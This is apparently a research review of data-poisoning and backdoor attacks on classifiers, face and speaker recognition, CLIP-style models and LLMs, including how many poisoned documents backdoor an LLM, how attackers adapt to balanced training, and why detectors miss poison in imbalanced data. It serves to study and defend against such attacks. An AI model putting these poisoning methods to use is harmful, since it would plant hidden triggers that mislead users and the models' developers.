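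Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that success depends strongly on which pair of classes the attacker chooses, but their figures show a weaker effect than that suggests. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the pair used in its original paper and 92% on random pairs. For convex polytope, the figures were 83% and 88%, a difference of about one standard error. This is weak evidence about backdoors because both attacks are triggerless and each comparison tests only one specific pair against random pairs.

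### How much of a class an attacker could control

Poisoning half or 80% of a class, as in the clean-label experiments on long-tailed data, assumes an unusually powerful attacker. To get a more realistic figure, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 ("frog") and 14 ("dog") of those images.

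An attacker who controlled that one source could poison 5% to 14% of a class collected this way. For a class of 100 pictures, that means 5 to 14 poisoned samples, well below the 50 that a clean-label attacker has for the smallest class in CIFAR10-LT. Clean-label attacks on small classes should therefore be even harder in practice than the results above suggest. But the search covered only common words. Most pictures of a rare animal or a private individual might be on one website, and an attacker who controlled that site could poison a much larger share of the class.

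### A fixed number in a growing dataset

Conversely, researchers working with very large datasets have asked whether a fixed number of poisoned samples becomes less effective as clean data accumulates. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models like CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures. Training makes a picture's vector similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the user classifies a picture by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". The attacker adds pictures that contain the trigger, with captions about the target.

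With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack worked equally well whether the training set had 50,000 samples or 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it worked on training sets of up to a million samples but weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that above some threshold number of poisoned pictures, adding clean data makes no difference.

This experiment used a "backdoor z-score" instead of ASR because training these models is expensive. The z-score compares the model's similarity score for two pictures with the trigger to its score for two ordinary pictures. A high z-score means that the trigger dominates the model's representation of a picture, but the picture could still end up near the wrong caption. Each point comes from eight models. The main experiment did measure ASR, which was only about 50% with 300 poisoned samples in 3 million,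 even though the z-score was high.

The threshold also depends on how the attacker places the trigger. With 75 poisoned pictures in 3 million, a patch always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions gave a z-score of almost zero. With many more poisoned pictures, random placement worked better.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

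The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises when text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack, and the increase exceeded 200 in all the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

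In these runs model size and data size grew together, and larger models may learn from fewer examples. Carlini and Terzis also found larger models easier to poison. The larger models could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results, and Carlini and Terzis kept model size fixed while they varied the dataset.

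Souly and colleagues then continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that makes it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them in total when each batch contained a lot of poison. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison, so packing the samples into fewer steps wastes some of them.

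If a poisoned sample changes the model a little each time training reaches it, adding clean data spaces those changes out but doesn't remove them, which would help explain why the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Training on clean data can still undo some of the effect. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Their finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned samples therefore holds for the amounts of clean data they tested, and Carlini and Terzis's result with 75 poisoned samples shows that dilution can eventually matter.

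### Growing a dataset and growing a class

Adding clean data to a whole dataset changes different quantities from adding it to one class, so these results don't show that class size is irrelevant, even though 250 documents work however much clean data there is. In the following example, an attacker adds 50 relabeled pictures to a set of ten classes with 500 pictures each, and then some part of the clean data grows tenfold (own arithmetic).

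| What grows tenfold | Clean target samples | Clean samples in each other class | p | s | Target size relative to a source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 1 |
| Every class | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Only the target | 5,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 10 |
| Only the other classes | 500 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.1 |

Enlarging every class and enlarging only the target class give the same s and the same number of clean target samples, but they could move ASR in opposite directions. Enlarging every class covers the source classes better and doesn't change majority bias. If only the target class grows, majority bias starts to help the attacker, and the source classes stay as thinly covered as before.

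Assuming Carlini and Terzis shrank their dataset at random, their experiment resembles the second row, because the number of captions about the target grows with the dataset. The gibberish experiment is closer to the last row. Ordinary text contains almost no random strings of tokens, so nearly all examples of the target behaviour are poisoned, however large the dataset. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when clean examples of the target become more common.

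A fine-tuning experiment has a similar limit. Souly and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000, and ASR still depended mostly on the number of poisoned samples. But the added samples were harmless instructions. The clean samples most relevant to the backdoor are harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and their number always equaled the number of poisoned samples. If correct examples close to the attacked inputs protect them, as Wang and colleagues found with rare images in *Attack of the Tails*, a hundredfold increase in harmless instructions should do little to prevent the attack.

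These results show that a low poisoning rate doesn't by itself protect a large class, but not whether a class with 5,000 samples is harder to attack than one with 100 when the rest of the dataset stays the same. Testing that requires the setup in the third row of the table, with a fixed number of poisoned samples and a trigger weak enough that the attack's success rate could differ between the two classes.

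### Poison in other classes

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) shows that poisoned samples labeled as one class can sometimes help an attack on another, which all the counts so far assume can't happen. The attacker in the paper wants to be able to make a model classify any image as any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K by choosing the right trigger.

The attacker starts with a pretrained classifier and finds 30 directions in its feature space that separate the classes well. Each class gets a code of 30 ones and zeros, which records whether the class average lies above or below the centre in each direction. The attacker draws this code as a grid of black and white squares in the corner of the image, covering 3.8% of the image's area. Similar classes get similar grids, so learning one grid helps the model recognise the others.

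Schneider and colleagues put exactly one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and varied the number in the other 900. As the number in the 900 classes increased, the attack success rate on the 100 rose from almost zero to over 70%. When each class had a random grid as its trigger instead, poisoning other classes did not raise this rate, so the effect depends on triggers with a shared structure.

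The random grids also show that the threshold can be abrupt. On ImageNet-1K, they reached an ASR of 2.1% with five poisoned pictures per class and 100% with eight. On larger versions of ImageNet, with the total fixed at 12,000 poisoned pictures, their ASR was 99.98% with 2,000 classes (six pictures per class) and 0.03% with 4,000 classes (three per class). The structured grids still reached 91.8% with three pictures per class, and 47.3% with 6,000 classes (two per class).

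With 2,000 classes, the average class has about 1,500 pictures, so six poisoned ones give an s of about 0.4% (own arithmetic). A label-changing attack can succeed almost every time even when poison makes up a tiny part of the target class. Poison doesn't have to dominate the class for the attack to succeed, though Pang and colleagues may be right that domination makes the trigger easier to learn. The number and share of poisoned samples fell together in the larger datasets, so these runs can't show which caused the random grids to collapse.

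The threshold also depends on how long the model trains. The model learned the structured grids gradually from the start, but it learned the random ones only after about 70 passes over the data, when it had begun to overfit. A victim who stops training early would therefore block the random grids unless the attacker adds more poisoned samples.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting a single class requires protecting the whole dataset. Someone who carefully checks the few pictures in a small class and finds only one that looks suspicious might wrongly consider the class safe. The attacker still needs at least that one mislabeled picture in these experiments, so a purely clean-label attacker couldn't use the method as it stands. ImageNet's classes are also fairly similar in size, and nobody appears to have tested whether poisoning the large classes of a long-tailed dataset would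 make its small classes vulnerable in the same way.

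## Whether vulnerability rises and falls with the number of samples per identity

Comparing a few large classes with a few small ones can miss a peak or dip in between. Face and voice recognition are good places to look for one because the amount of data per person varies so much. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) seems to be the only study that plots backdoor success against the number of images per person. It reports a bell-shaped curve that peaks at around 100 images.

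### A peak near 100 images per person

Unnervik trained FaceNet, a common face recognition network, on CASIA-WebFace, which has almost 500,000 photographs of more than 10,000 celebrities. Each attack had an "impostor" (the source identity) and a "victim" (the target identity). The attacker copied the impostor's training photographs, added a checkerboard to the cheek, and labeled the copies as the victim. Unnervik chose 16 people and trained one model for each of the 240 ordered pairs, so each person was the victim in 15 models and the impostor in another 15.

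An attack counted as successful only if overall clean accuracy, ASR, accuracy on the impostor's clean photographs, and accuracy on the victim's clean photographs all reached 80%. Unnervik added the last two criteria because some models had a high ASR but no longer recognized the impostor or the victim, a failure that barely affects overall accuracy, which is averaged over 10,000 people. By this standard, 94 of the 240 attacks succeeded, or 39% (own arithmetic).

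That rate is low partly because the system is open-set, as most deployed face recognisers are. An open-set system turns each face into a vector and compares vectors, so it can also handle people who were not in the training data. Voth (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for a fixed list of classes perform poorly in such systems. The low rate is useful here because a rise and fall in vulnerability would not be visible if nearly every attack succeeded.

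Success rates ranged from 0% to 73% for victims and from 7% to 60% for impostors. When Unnervik plotted them against the number of photographs, both curves peaked near 100 and then slowly declined. He thinks the attack did poorly at low counts because the network had too little information to tell the person from everyone else. He finds the decline at high counts harder to explain, but suspects a difference in sample variability. A person with many photographs is usually paired with someone who has far fewer, and this imbalance may make the attack fail.

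### What could produce the curve

The rise in vulnerability as samples increase may have little to do with backdoors. If the network can't recognise a person, the attack fails Unnervik's test even if the trigger works. Small test sets make this worse. Unnervik holds out 30% of each person's photographs, so someone with 20 photographs would have six for testing, and the model could get at most one wrong and still pass. A model that is right 85% of the time would pass about 78% of the time for that person and about 95% of the time for someone with 492 photographs (own arithmetic).

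Unnervik gives exact counts for the four Black people in the sample, who have 492, 311, 171 and 134 photographs. All four are past the peak, yet the success rates with them as victims were 73%, 73%, 60% and 40%. Unnervik does not say which rate goes with which count. The four rates average 62%, compared with 32% for the other twelve people (own arithmetic). The gap between 73% and 40% is only five models out of 15, which could be chance. The evidence that vulnerability declines above 100 photographs is therefore weak for victims.

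Unnervik's results by ethnicity also let us separate the pairs involving these four people. The table lists these four as "large", although some of the other twelve may also have more than 100 photographs.

| Impostor | Victim | Models | Successful attacks (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 12 | 92% |
| Large | Other | 48 | 25% |
| Other | Large | 48 | 54% |
| Other | Other | 132 | 34% |

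Large impostors did worst when the victim was one of the other twelve, possibly because the attacker copies every training photograph of the impostor, so m grows with the impostor's class. Suppose the impostor has 311 photographs and the victim has 50. After the split, about 218 poisoned copies join 35 clean photographs of the victim, which gives an s of 86% (own arithmetic). Unnervik weights the loss so that every identity counts equally, however many samples it has. The clean photographs therefore receive 14% of the victim's weight, and the model may fail to recognise the victim. The attack would then count as a failure even if the trigger worked every time.

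The backdoor succeeded in 11 of the 12 models that paired two identities with many samples, which Unnervik attributes to the two classes being similar in size. Facial similarity might also help, although backdoors between people of the same ethnicity among the other twelve succeeded only 42% of the time (my calculation).

If results are best when paired identities have similar numbers of photographs, the choice of pairs could produce the bell curve by itself. Among three people with 20, 100 and 500 photographs, the middle person differs from each of the others by a factor of five, while the other two differ from each other by a factor of 25. The middle person would therefore have the best average results across partners. With 100, 500 and 2,500 photographs, the peak would move to 500. The peak near 100 may therefore reflect the sizes of the 16 classes Unnervik chose. He presents it only as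 a finding about his own experimental setup.

### Many speakers, one amount of poison

Voice recognition could provide a larger test. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) attacked up to 50 speakers in a single model. They used VoxCeleb2, which has recordings of 5,994 speakers, and gave each target its own short click as a trigger. They added the click to some of the other speakers' recordings and relabeled those recordings as the target's.

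With 50 targets and clicks at a fixed loudness, ASR ranged from 50% to 93%. Each target received about 414 poisoned recordings on average, while a typical speaker had about 21 clean ones (own arithmetic). The number of poisoned recordings was therefore roughly the same for each target, and they outnumbered the clean ones for almost every target. A target with 10 clean recordings would have an s of 98%, and one with 100 would still have an s of 81%.

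Fortier and colleagues suggest that ASR varies because some clicks are easier to learn than others. They do not break the results down by recordings per speaker. Even if they did, each speaker is tied to one click, so the effect of the click would be hard to separate from the effect of the number of recordings. Rotating the clicks among the same 50 speakers over several runs would separate them. Plotting each speaker's average ASR against their number of clean recordings would then give a 50-point curve at nearly constant m.

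In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues tried to impersonate people with no training samples. A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, who need not have been in the training data. The researchers targeted the training speaker who sounded most like the person they wanted to impersonate. For several pairs with a similarity score above 0.80, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although it failed for some equally similar pairs. For pairs with scores between 0.33 and 0.73, the success rate was mostly below 20%.

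So a person who contributed nothing to the training set can still be vulnerable if it includes someone similar enough. Larger datasets make a close match more likely. In *MASTERKEY* (2023), a study of backdoors in speaker verification, the similarity between unseen speakers and their closest match in the public data rose with the number of public speakers, passing 0.7 at 900 speakers. Most people in Fortier and colleagues' test set had a closest match of 0.50 to 0.70, so only a minority are vulnerable in this way.

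### Differences between people that count can't explain

Some experiments use the same amount of data for every person and still find large differences between them. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper, a speech-to-text model, to output a fixed phrase whenever a particular person spoke. The person's voice is the trigger, so the person is not a target class. The attacker controls the fine-tuning.

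Each of the five targeted speakers had 20 minutes of training audio, made up of two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning model. The backdoor worked on 90.2% of one speaker's new recordings, but only on 49.9% to 67.7% for the other four. These figures are averages over three runs with standard deviations of 7 to 25 points, so the order of the four means little. The gap between the first speaker and the rest is still fairly large, and the amount of audio can't explain it.

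Krčo and colleagues also trained on two, four or six minutes of real recordings of the first speaker, filling the rest of the 20 minutes with synthetic speech. Success stayed between 90% and 91%, but this doesn't show that the number of samples makes no difference, because only the mix of real and synthetic speech changed. When they dropped the synthetic speech and trained on two minutes of audio in total, success fell to 72.6%. All the target speaker's training audio carries the false transcript, so this comparison is closer to varying m than to varying the number of clean samples.

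*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) reports an ASR between 97.0% and 98.3% for each of the ten most-photographed people in a face dataset. They were chosen as hard cases, on the reasoning that a network recognises celebrities most easily. The results could not show a peak or a dip in vulnerability, because they cover only the top ten people and all ten are near the ceiling. The photo counts also come from a different dataset from the one used to train the network. In addition, the attacker edits the network's weights directly, so no poisoned samples have to compete with clean ones.

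### Four traffic signs

The results for the four target classes in *Wicked Oddities*, mentioned earlier as evidence against the small-class view, might look like a dip in vulnerability followed by a recovery. The classes are traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, and the attacker applies SIG to 10% of the target class. The last column gives the results when the attacker uses a pretrained network to pick the images that least resemble the rest of their class.

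| Class number | Training images | Poisoned images (own arithmetic) | ASR, random selection | ASR, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 150 | 48.1% | 57.1% |
| 11 | 900 | 90 | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| 16 | 300 | 30 | 1.7% | 24.4% |
| 37 | 150 | 15 | 16.3% | 27.8% |

When the attacker picks the images to poison at random, the ASR is near zero for the class of 300 images and about 15 points higher for the class of 150. The difference shrinks to 3 points when the attacker selects the images deliberately. The dip at 300 therefore depends heavily on which 30 images the attacker poisoned, and a different random draw might have removed it.

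The classes of different sizes are also different signs, and even classes of the same size can differ in how easy they are to attack. *MetaPoison* (2020), a study of clean-label poisoning without a trigger, attacked every pair of classes in a class-balanced tenth of CIFAR-10. Pictures of frogs were the easiest to get misclassified, and trucks were the hardest.

Success rates at four sample counts would look non-monotonic most of the time even if the number of samples per identity had no effect. Four different rates can fall in 24 orders, and only two of them, steadily up and steadily down, are monotonic. The other 22 (92%) contain at least one turn. A turn is therefore no evidence of a non-monotonic relationship unless it reappears with other classes or in other runs.

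The ASR for the largest class may also not be a good measure of the backdoor. It barely rose, from 47.6% to 48.1% to 48.7%, when *Wicked Oddities* poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of the class. On CIFAR-10, the same increase in poison raised SIG's ASR from 50% to 78%. The attack on the largest class may have hit a ceiling, or the wave pattern may be making the model misread other signs as this common one even without a backdoor. Testing a clean model on the same altered images would show which explanation is right.

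The paper also tests attacks on one person in a dataset of the 50 people with the most images in PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures. That person's class has 322 training images, about three times the average. When the poisoned images were selected at random, SIG's attack success rate was 13% with 20% of the class poisoned (about 64 images) and 29% with half of it poisoned. So a person with many photographs isn't necessarily an easy target for a clean-label attack, but we can't tell from one person how success changes with the number of images.

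### How a dip or a peak could arise

Both shapes are plausible, because several effects of class size pull in opposite directions. A dip, or U shape, could arise if weak representation makes small classes easy targets while majority bias or varied content makes large ones easy. Classes of middling size would have neither weakness. As a simple illustration, suppose an attacker adds m poisoned samples to a class with n clean ones, and vulnerability is the sum of two terms:

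V = a × m / (m + n) + b × ln(m + n).

The first term is the poison share of the target label, which falls as the class grows. The second is the head start of a common label, which rises. Setting the slope to zero puts the lowest point at

n = (a/b − 1) × m,

provided that a is larger than b. If a is five times b, the safest class has four times as many clean samples as poisoned ones. That is 40 clean samples against an attacker with 10 poisoned ones, and 200 against an attacker with 50. In this model no class size is safest in general, because the lowest point moves with the attacker's budget. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured a or b.

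A peak, or inverted U, could arise if an attack needs two things, one that becomes easier with more samples and one that becomes harder. Unnervik's definition of success combines two such requirements, because the model has to recognise the victim and also respond to the trigger. Suppose it recognises the victim in 40%, 90% and 98% of runs with 20, 100 and 500 photographs, and the trigger works in 90%, 80% and 35% of them. If the two are independent, the share of successful attacks is 36%, 72% and 34%. Success peaks at 100 photographs even though the trigger works less often as the class grows, so a measured peak in "success" is compatible with an ASR that only falls.

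A simpler reason to expect vulnerability to clean-label attacks to rise at the low end is that a small class can supply only a few poisoned samples. Liu and colleagues found a rise like this in few-shot learning. In *SABRE-FL* (2025), several users jointly adapted a pretrained model with 2 to 16 pictures per class. ASR also rose with the number of pictures, and passed 85% on two of the datasets at 16. The paper suggests that the model memorises the poisoned samples better when it has more pictures. Both studies enlarged all classes together, and neither tested enough pictures per class to show whether vulnerability declines at several hundred.

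### People missing from the benchmarks

Face experiments often exclude people with few images, so they don't show how vulnerability changes at low counts. One widely used collection contains faces of 1,595 people from YouTube videos, with tens to thousands of images each. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) drops everyone with fewer than 100 images, which leaves 1,283 people. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) takes 100 people from the same collection and uses exactly 120 images of each, so the number of images per person does not vary.

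These choices make sense for testing a trigger or a detector, because a model needs enough images to recognise people. But if Unnervik's curve is right, a dataset in which everyone has at least 100 images covers only the range where vulnerability falls as the number of images grows. A researcher who analysed it would conclude that people with fewer images are easier to attack, although the opposite might be true for people with fewer than 100.

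### One person at several sizes

To separate the effect of the number of photographs from the effect of their content, an experimenter could use the same people at every sample size. The experiment could take 20 people with at least 740 photographs each, set aside 100 of each person's photographs for testing, and draw training sets of 20 to 640 from the rest, with each smaller set included in the next larger one. Everyone else's data would stay the same. In a dataset of 500,000 images, cutting one person from 640 photographs to 20 removes about 0.1% of the total, so the poisoning rate and the length of training hardly change, unlike in experiments that shrink most of a benchmark at once.

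The attacker would add relabeled photographs of a fixed impostor in two series, one with m held at 20 and the other with s held at 20%.

| Clean photographs of the target | First series, m = 20: s | Second series, s = 20%: m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5 |
| 40 | 33% | 10 |
| 80 | 20% | 20 |
| 160 | 11% | 40 |
| 320 | 6% | 80 |
| 640 | 3% | 160 |

The two series share the condition with 80 photographs, so there are 11 conditions. With 20 people and five runs each, the experiment would need 1,100 poisoned models, about a tenth as many as Abad and colleagues trained, plus clean models for the baseline. Five runs may be too few to give a reliable curve for each person, but the average over 20 people would be based on 100 runs per condition. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same number of trials per experiment because studies with few trials are unreliable.

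If ASR is flat in the first series, extra clean photographs of the target don't protect against a given number of poisoned ones. If it is flat only in the second, the share of poisoned photographs matters. If it falls in the first series and rises in the second, both the number and the share matter. The experimenter should report ASR separately from the model's accuracy on the victim and the impostor, because combining them can create a peak, as in the example above. The trigger should also be weak enough to fail fairly often, like Unnervik's checkerboard.

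A real peak or dip would appear in ASR itself after subtracting a clean model's errors, and at a similar number of photographs for most of the 20 people. Repeating the first series with 40 poisoned photographs would show whether the turning point moves with that number. Varying the impostor's number of photographs while keeping m fixed would need another series, because Unnervik's design links the two.

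## What rebalanced training and poison detection do under class imbalance

Developers often correct for uneven class sizes during training. If majority bias makes large target classes easier to attack, or weak representation makes small ones easier to attack, balancing the training should shrink the difference. But these corrections rely on the number of samples in each class, which an attacker changes by adding mislabeled samples.

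### Three ways to balance training

Re-sampling makes every class appear equally often during training by repeating samples from rare classes or discarding samples from common ones. Re-weighting keeps the data unchanged and multiplies each sample's loss by a weight that is larger for rare classes.

Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training set to that class's score, or logit, when computing the training loss. This term favors common classes, so the network doesn't need to learn that preference. The developer leaves the term out when the model makes predictions.

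Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cats and 100 dogs, and an attacker adds 20 pictures with a trigger, labeled either "cat" or "dog". The training code identifies classes only by label, so it treats the poisoned pictures like any others in their assigned class. The table shows the effect of giving the two labels equal weight, calculated for this report.

| | Poison labeled "cat" | Poison labeled "dog" |
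|---|---|---|
| Pictures with that label | 1,020 | 120 |
| s, poison share of the label | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary training: poison's share of the total weight | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Re-weighting: weight of each poisoned picture | 0.55 | 4.67 |
| Re-weighting: poison's share of the total weight | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Re-sampling by repetition: uses of poisoned pictures in 1,120 draws | 11 | 93 |
| Re-sampling by discarding: poisoned pictures left | 2 | 20 |
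| Logit adjustment: initial pull of each poisoned picture, relative to ordinary training | 0.18 | 1.79 |

The last row describes a network that still gives both classes equal scores. In ordinary training, it assigns each label a probability of 50%, so every picture pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.5. With logit adjustment, the probability of "dog" starts at 120/1,120, or 11%, so a picture labeled "dog" pulls with a strength of 0.89.

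With K classes, full balancing changes the poison's share of the total weight from p to s/K. The poison gains weight if its label has fewer samples than the average class and loses weight if it has more. In this respect, balancing helps attacks on small target classes and hinders attacks on large ones.

A large label-changing attack can also undo the correction. In the long-tailed CIFAR-10 example, 1,400 poisoned pictures increase the smallest class from 100 samples to 1,500, slightly more than the average class. Re-weighting then barely changes the poison's share of the total weight, which goes from 10% to 9.3%. Balancing would give the class's 100 clean pictures a tenth of the total weight without the attack, but they get only about 0.7% with it.

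A clean-label attacker doesn't change the number of pictures in each class. If the attacker poisons half of any class in the long-tailed set, re-weighting gives the poison 5% of the total weight, whether that half is 50 pictures in the smallest class or 2,500 in the largest. Balanced training can therefore help show whether clean-label attacks fail on small classes because the poison has too little weight or because there are too few poisoned pictures.

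### Logit adjustment on poisoned data

Pang and colleagues repeated their four attacks with logit adjustment. The table compares the results with those from the previous experiments. Each cell gives ASR in per cent for large, medium and small target classes, in that order.

| Dataset and attack | Without logit adjustment | With logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT, WaNet | 95.1 / 95.8 / 96.6 | 92.2 / 96.2 / 98.1 |
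| CIFAR10-LT, IAB | 93.5 / 92.3 / 93.9 | 74.8 / 91.0 / 97.5 |
| CIFAR10-LT, label-consistent | 86.7 / 94.8 / 33.7 | 85.7 / 93.6 / 31.2 |
| CIFAR10-LT, SIG | 90.8 / 84.6 / 41.4 | 90.5 / 92.8 / 72.8 |
| CIFAR100-LT, WaNet | 92.6 / 93.3 / 92.7 | 92.3 / 92.8 / 94.6 |
| CIFAR100-LT, IAB | 98.1 / 98.2 / 97.7 | 97.1 / 98.2 / 98.4 |
| CIFAR100-LT, label-consistent | 41.0 / 46.6 / 4.6 | 43.5 / 61.8 / 1.5 |
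| CIFAR100-LT, SIG | 95.5 / 92.2 / 90.1 | 94.9 / 94.1 / 92.1 |

As expected from the arithmetic, ASR fell for large targets in seven of the eight rows and rose for small targets in six. All three exceptions involve the label-consistent attack. Many of the changes are too small to mean much without knowing the spread between runs, but two are large.

The first is the 19-point fall for IAB when the target class was large. With logit adjustment, IAB succeeded on 89% of triggered pictures from large source classes and 64% of those from small ones. Logit adjustment also raised clean accuracy on the small classes from roughly 63% to 84%, so it probably removed some ordinary mistakes that had counted as attack successes.

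The second is SIG's 31-point rise on small targets in CIFAR10-LT. The gap in ASR between large and small targets shrank from 49 points to 18 even though the attacker poisoned the same number of pictures, so a shortage of poisoned pictures can't be the whole reason SIG failed on small classes before. For the label-consistent attack, the gap stayed at about 54 points, which fits that explanation much better.

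We can't tell from these results whether SIG improved because logit adjustment removed majority bias or because it strengthened the influence of each poisoned image. An experimenter could test this by applying the correction after training instead, subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from the model's scores. This removes the bias toward common classes without changing what the model learned from the poison. If SIG improved just as much, majority bias would be the better explanation.

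Pang and colleagues write that logit adjustment "sometimes hinders" attacks, possibly because it moves the boundary between clean and backdoored images. They did not test re-weighting.

Lin and colleagues also tried logit adjustment on CIFAR-10, with BadNets as the attack. It weakened the attack most where the classes were most uneven, but the backdoor still worked on the vast majority of triggered images. At an imbalance ratio of 200, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 94.3%, and at 100 it fell from 100% to 97.4%. At ratios of 2 and 10, it changed by less than half a percentage point.

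### Attackers who expect balanced training

Apart from any effect of class size, balancing can interfere with an attack because the attacker planned for a different training method. Mishra, He and Wang (2023), in *Towards Effective Data Poisoning for Imbalanced Classification*, study clean-label attacks that use gradient matching. The training code uses the gradient to adjust the network's parameters. The attacker alters a few training pictures so that their combined gradient resembles one that would make the network misclassify a chosen test picture.

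If the victim re-samples or re-weights the data, the training gradients no longer match the ones the attacker prepared for, and the attack gets weaker. Mishra and colleagues modified the attack in two ways to remove this mismatch. They report that this raised the success rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by up to 32% under re-sampling and up to 51% under re-weighting.

Their abstract doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. From a starting rate of 20%, a gain of 51 points would reach 71%, but a relative gain of 51% would reach only about 30%. Both figures are also the best results, not averages. Either way, a developer shouldn't count on balancing as a defence against someone who knows or guesses that it will happen.

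The attacks target particular test images, not every input with a trigger, so the size of the improvement may differ for backdoors. A label-changing backdoor such as BadNets doesn't require the attacker to predict the victim's gradients, so there is no comparable mismatch to exploit.

### Why detectors miss poison in uneven data

Many poison detectors also depend on class statistics. Activation clustering trains a network on the suspect data, records the activity of its last hidden layer, and clusters the samples. A common rule is to treat the smaller of two clusters within a label as poison. ASSET searches small batches of data for the most suspicious samples. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it often does when a trigger is present.

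Lin and colleagues tested these three on step-imbalanced MNIST poisoned with BadNets. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned samples found, followed by the percentage of clean samples wrongly flagged.

| IR | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8 / 10.4 | 88.1 / 38.0 | 98.9 / 17.5 |
| 10 | 57.2 / 8.9 | 97.5 / 53.1 | 100.0 / 56.8 |
| 100 | 31.5 / 0.8 | 33.3 / 52.7 | 100.0 / 84.3 |
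| 200 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 |

At an IR of 200, all three detectors flagged almost nothing. Detection did not always decline steadily as the IR rose. ASSET found more poison at an IR of 10 than at 2, although at 10 it also flagged over half of the clean samples. SCALE-UP went from flagging 84% of clean samples to 0.2%, which looks more like the result of a threshold that no longer suits the data than of a gradually weakening signal.

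The likely problem for activation clustering is the proportion of target-label images that are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% and an IR of 200, about 19 poisoned images carry the label "0" alongside 6,000 real zeros. An algorithm that splits these into two groups can easily separate upright zeros from slanted ones and leave the poison spread across both. If the attacker instead chose a class with 30 images and added 60 poisoned ones, the poison would form the larger cluster, and the usual rule of flagging the smaller cluster would flag the clean images. The method works best when the poison is a clear minority of its label but not a tiny one.

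The number of poisoned samples may also explain some of the decline. At a constant poisoning rate of 0.3%, the number falls from about 99 at an IR of 2 to 19 at an IR of 200 (my calculation), and a group of 19 is harder to find in any dataset. To control for this, an experimenter could hide 19 poisoned images in a balanced dataset, using a trigger strong enough for the attack to work.

Lin and colleagues say ASSET struggles because many small batches contain little or no poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, about two thirds of batches of 128 samples would contain none. But that proportion would be the same at every imbalance ratio, so it can't explain why detection got worse as imbalance increased.

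Class imbalance also weakens defences with mathematical guarantees. DPA, one such defence, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so each poisoned sample can affect only one vote. Lin and colleagues used 50 parts on CIFAR-10. At an IR of 200, a minority class has 25 images, so at least half of the models are trained without any and can't learn to predict that class. The share of test images for which DPA could guarantee a correct answer fell from 56.2% on balanced data to 14.8%. Ordinary accuracy would also fall with so few images, so not all of this loss reflects weaker protection against poisoning.

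### Testing each sample with noise

The detector that Lin and colleagues propose, RPP (Randomized Probability Perturbation), checks how stable each prediction is. It relies on the observation that a trigger usually keeps the model's prediction fixed when someone adds random noise to the picture, while noise changes the predictions for clean pictures more. The detector works as follows:

- Train a preliminary model on the suspect data, long enough for it to learn any backdoor.
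- Make three noisy copies of each sample. For each copy, find the largest change in the probability of any class, and average the three results to get the sample's score.
- Compute the same score for 100 samples known to be clean, called the calibration set.
- Flag every suspect sample whose score is no higher than the sixth-lowest score in the calibration set.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a method for setting thresholds from a set of trusted examples. It adjusts to each dataset, falling from about 0.5 on balanced data to about 0.001 at an IR of 200. This drop suggests that imbalance makes many clean predictions extremely stable as well. Most of these are probably predictions of the majority class, because noise tends to push an uncertain picture towards that class.

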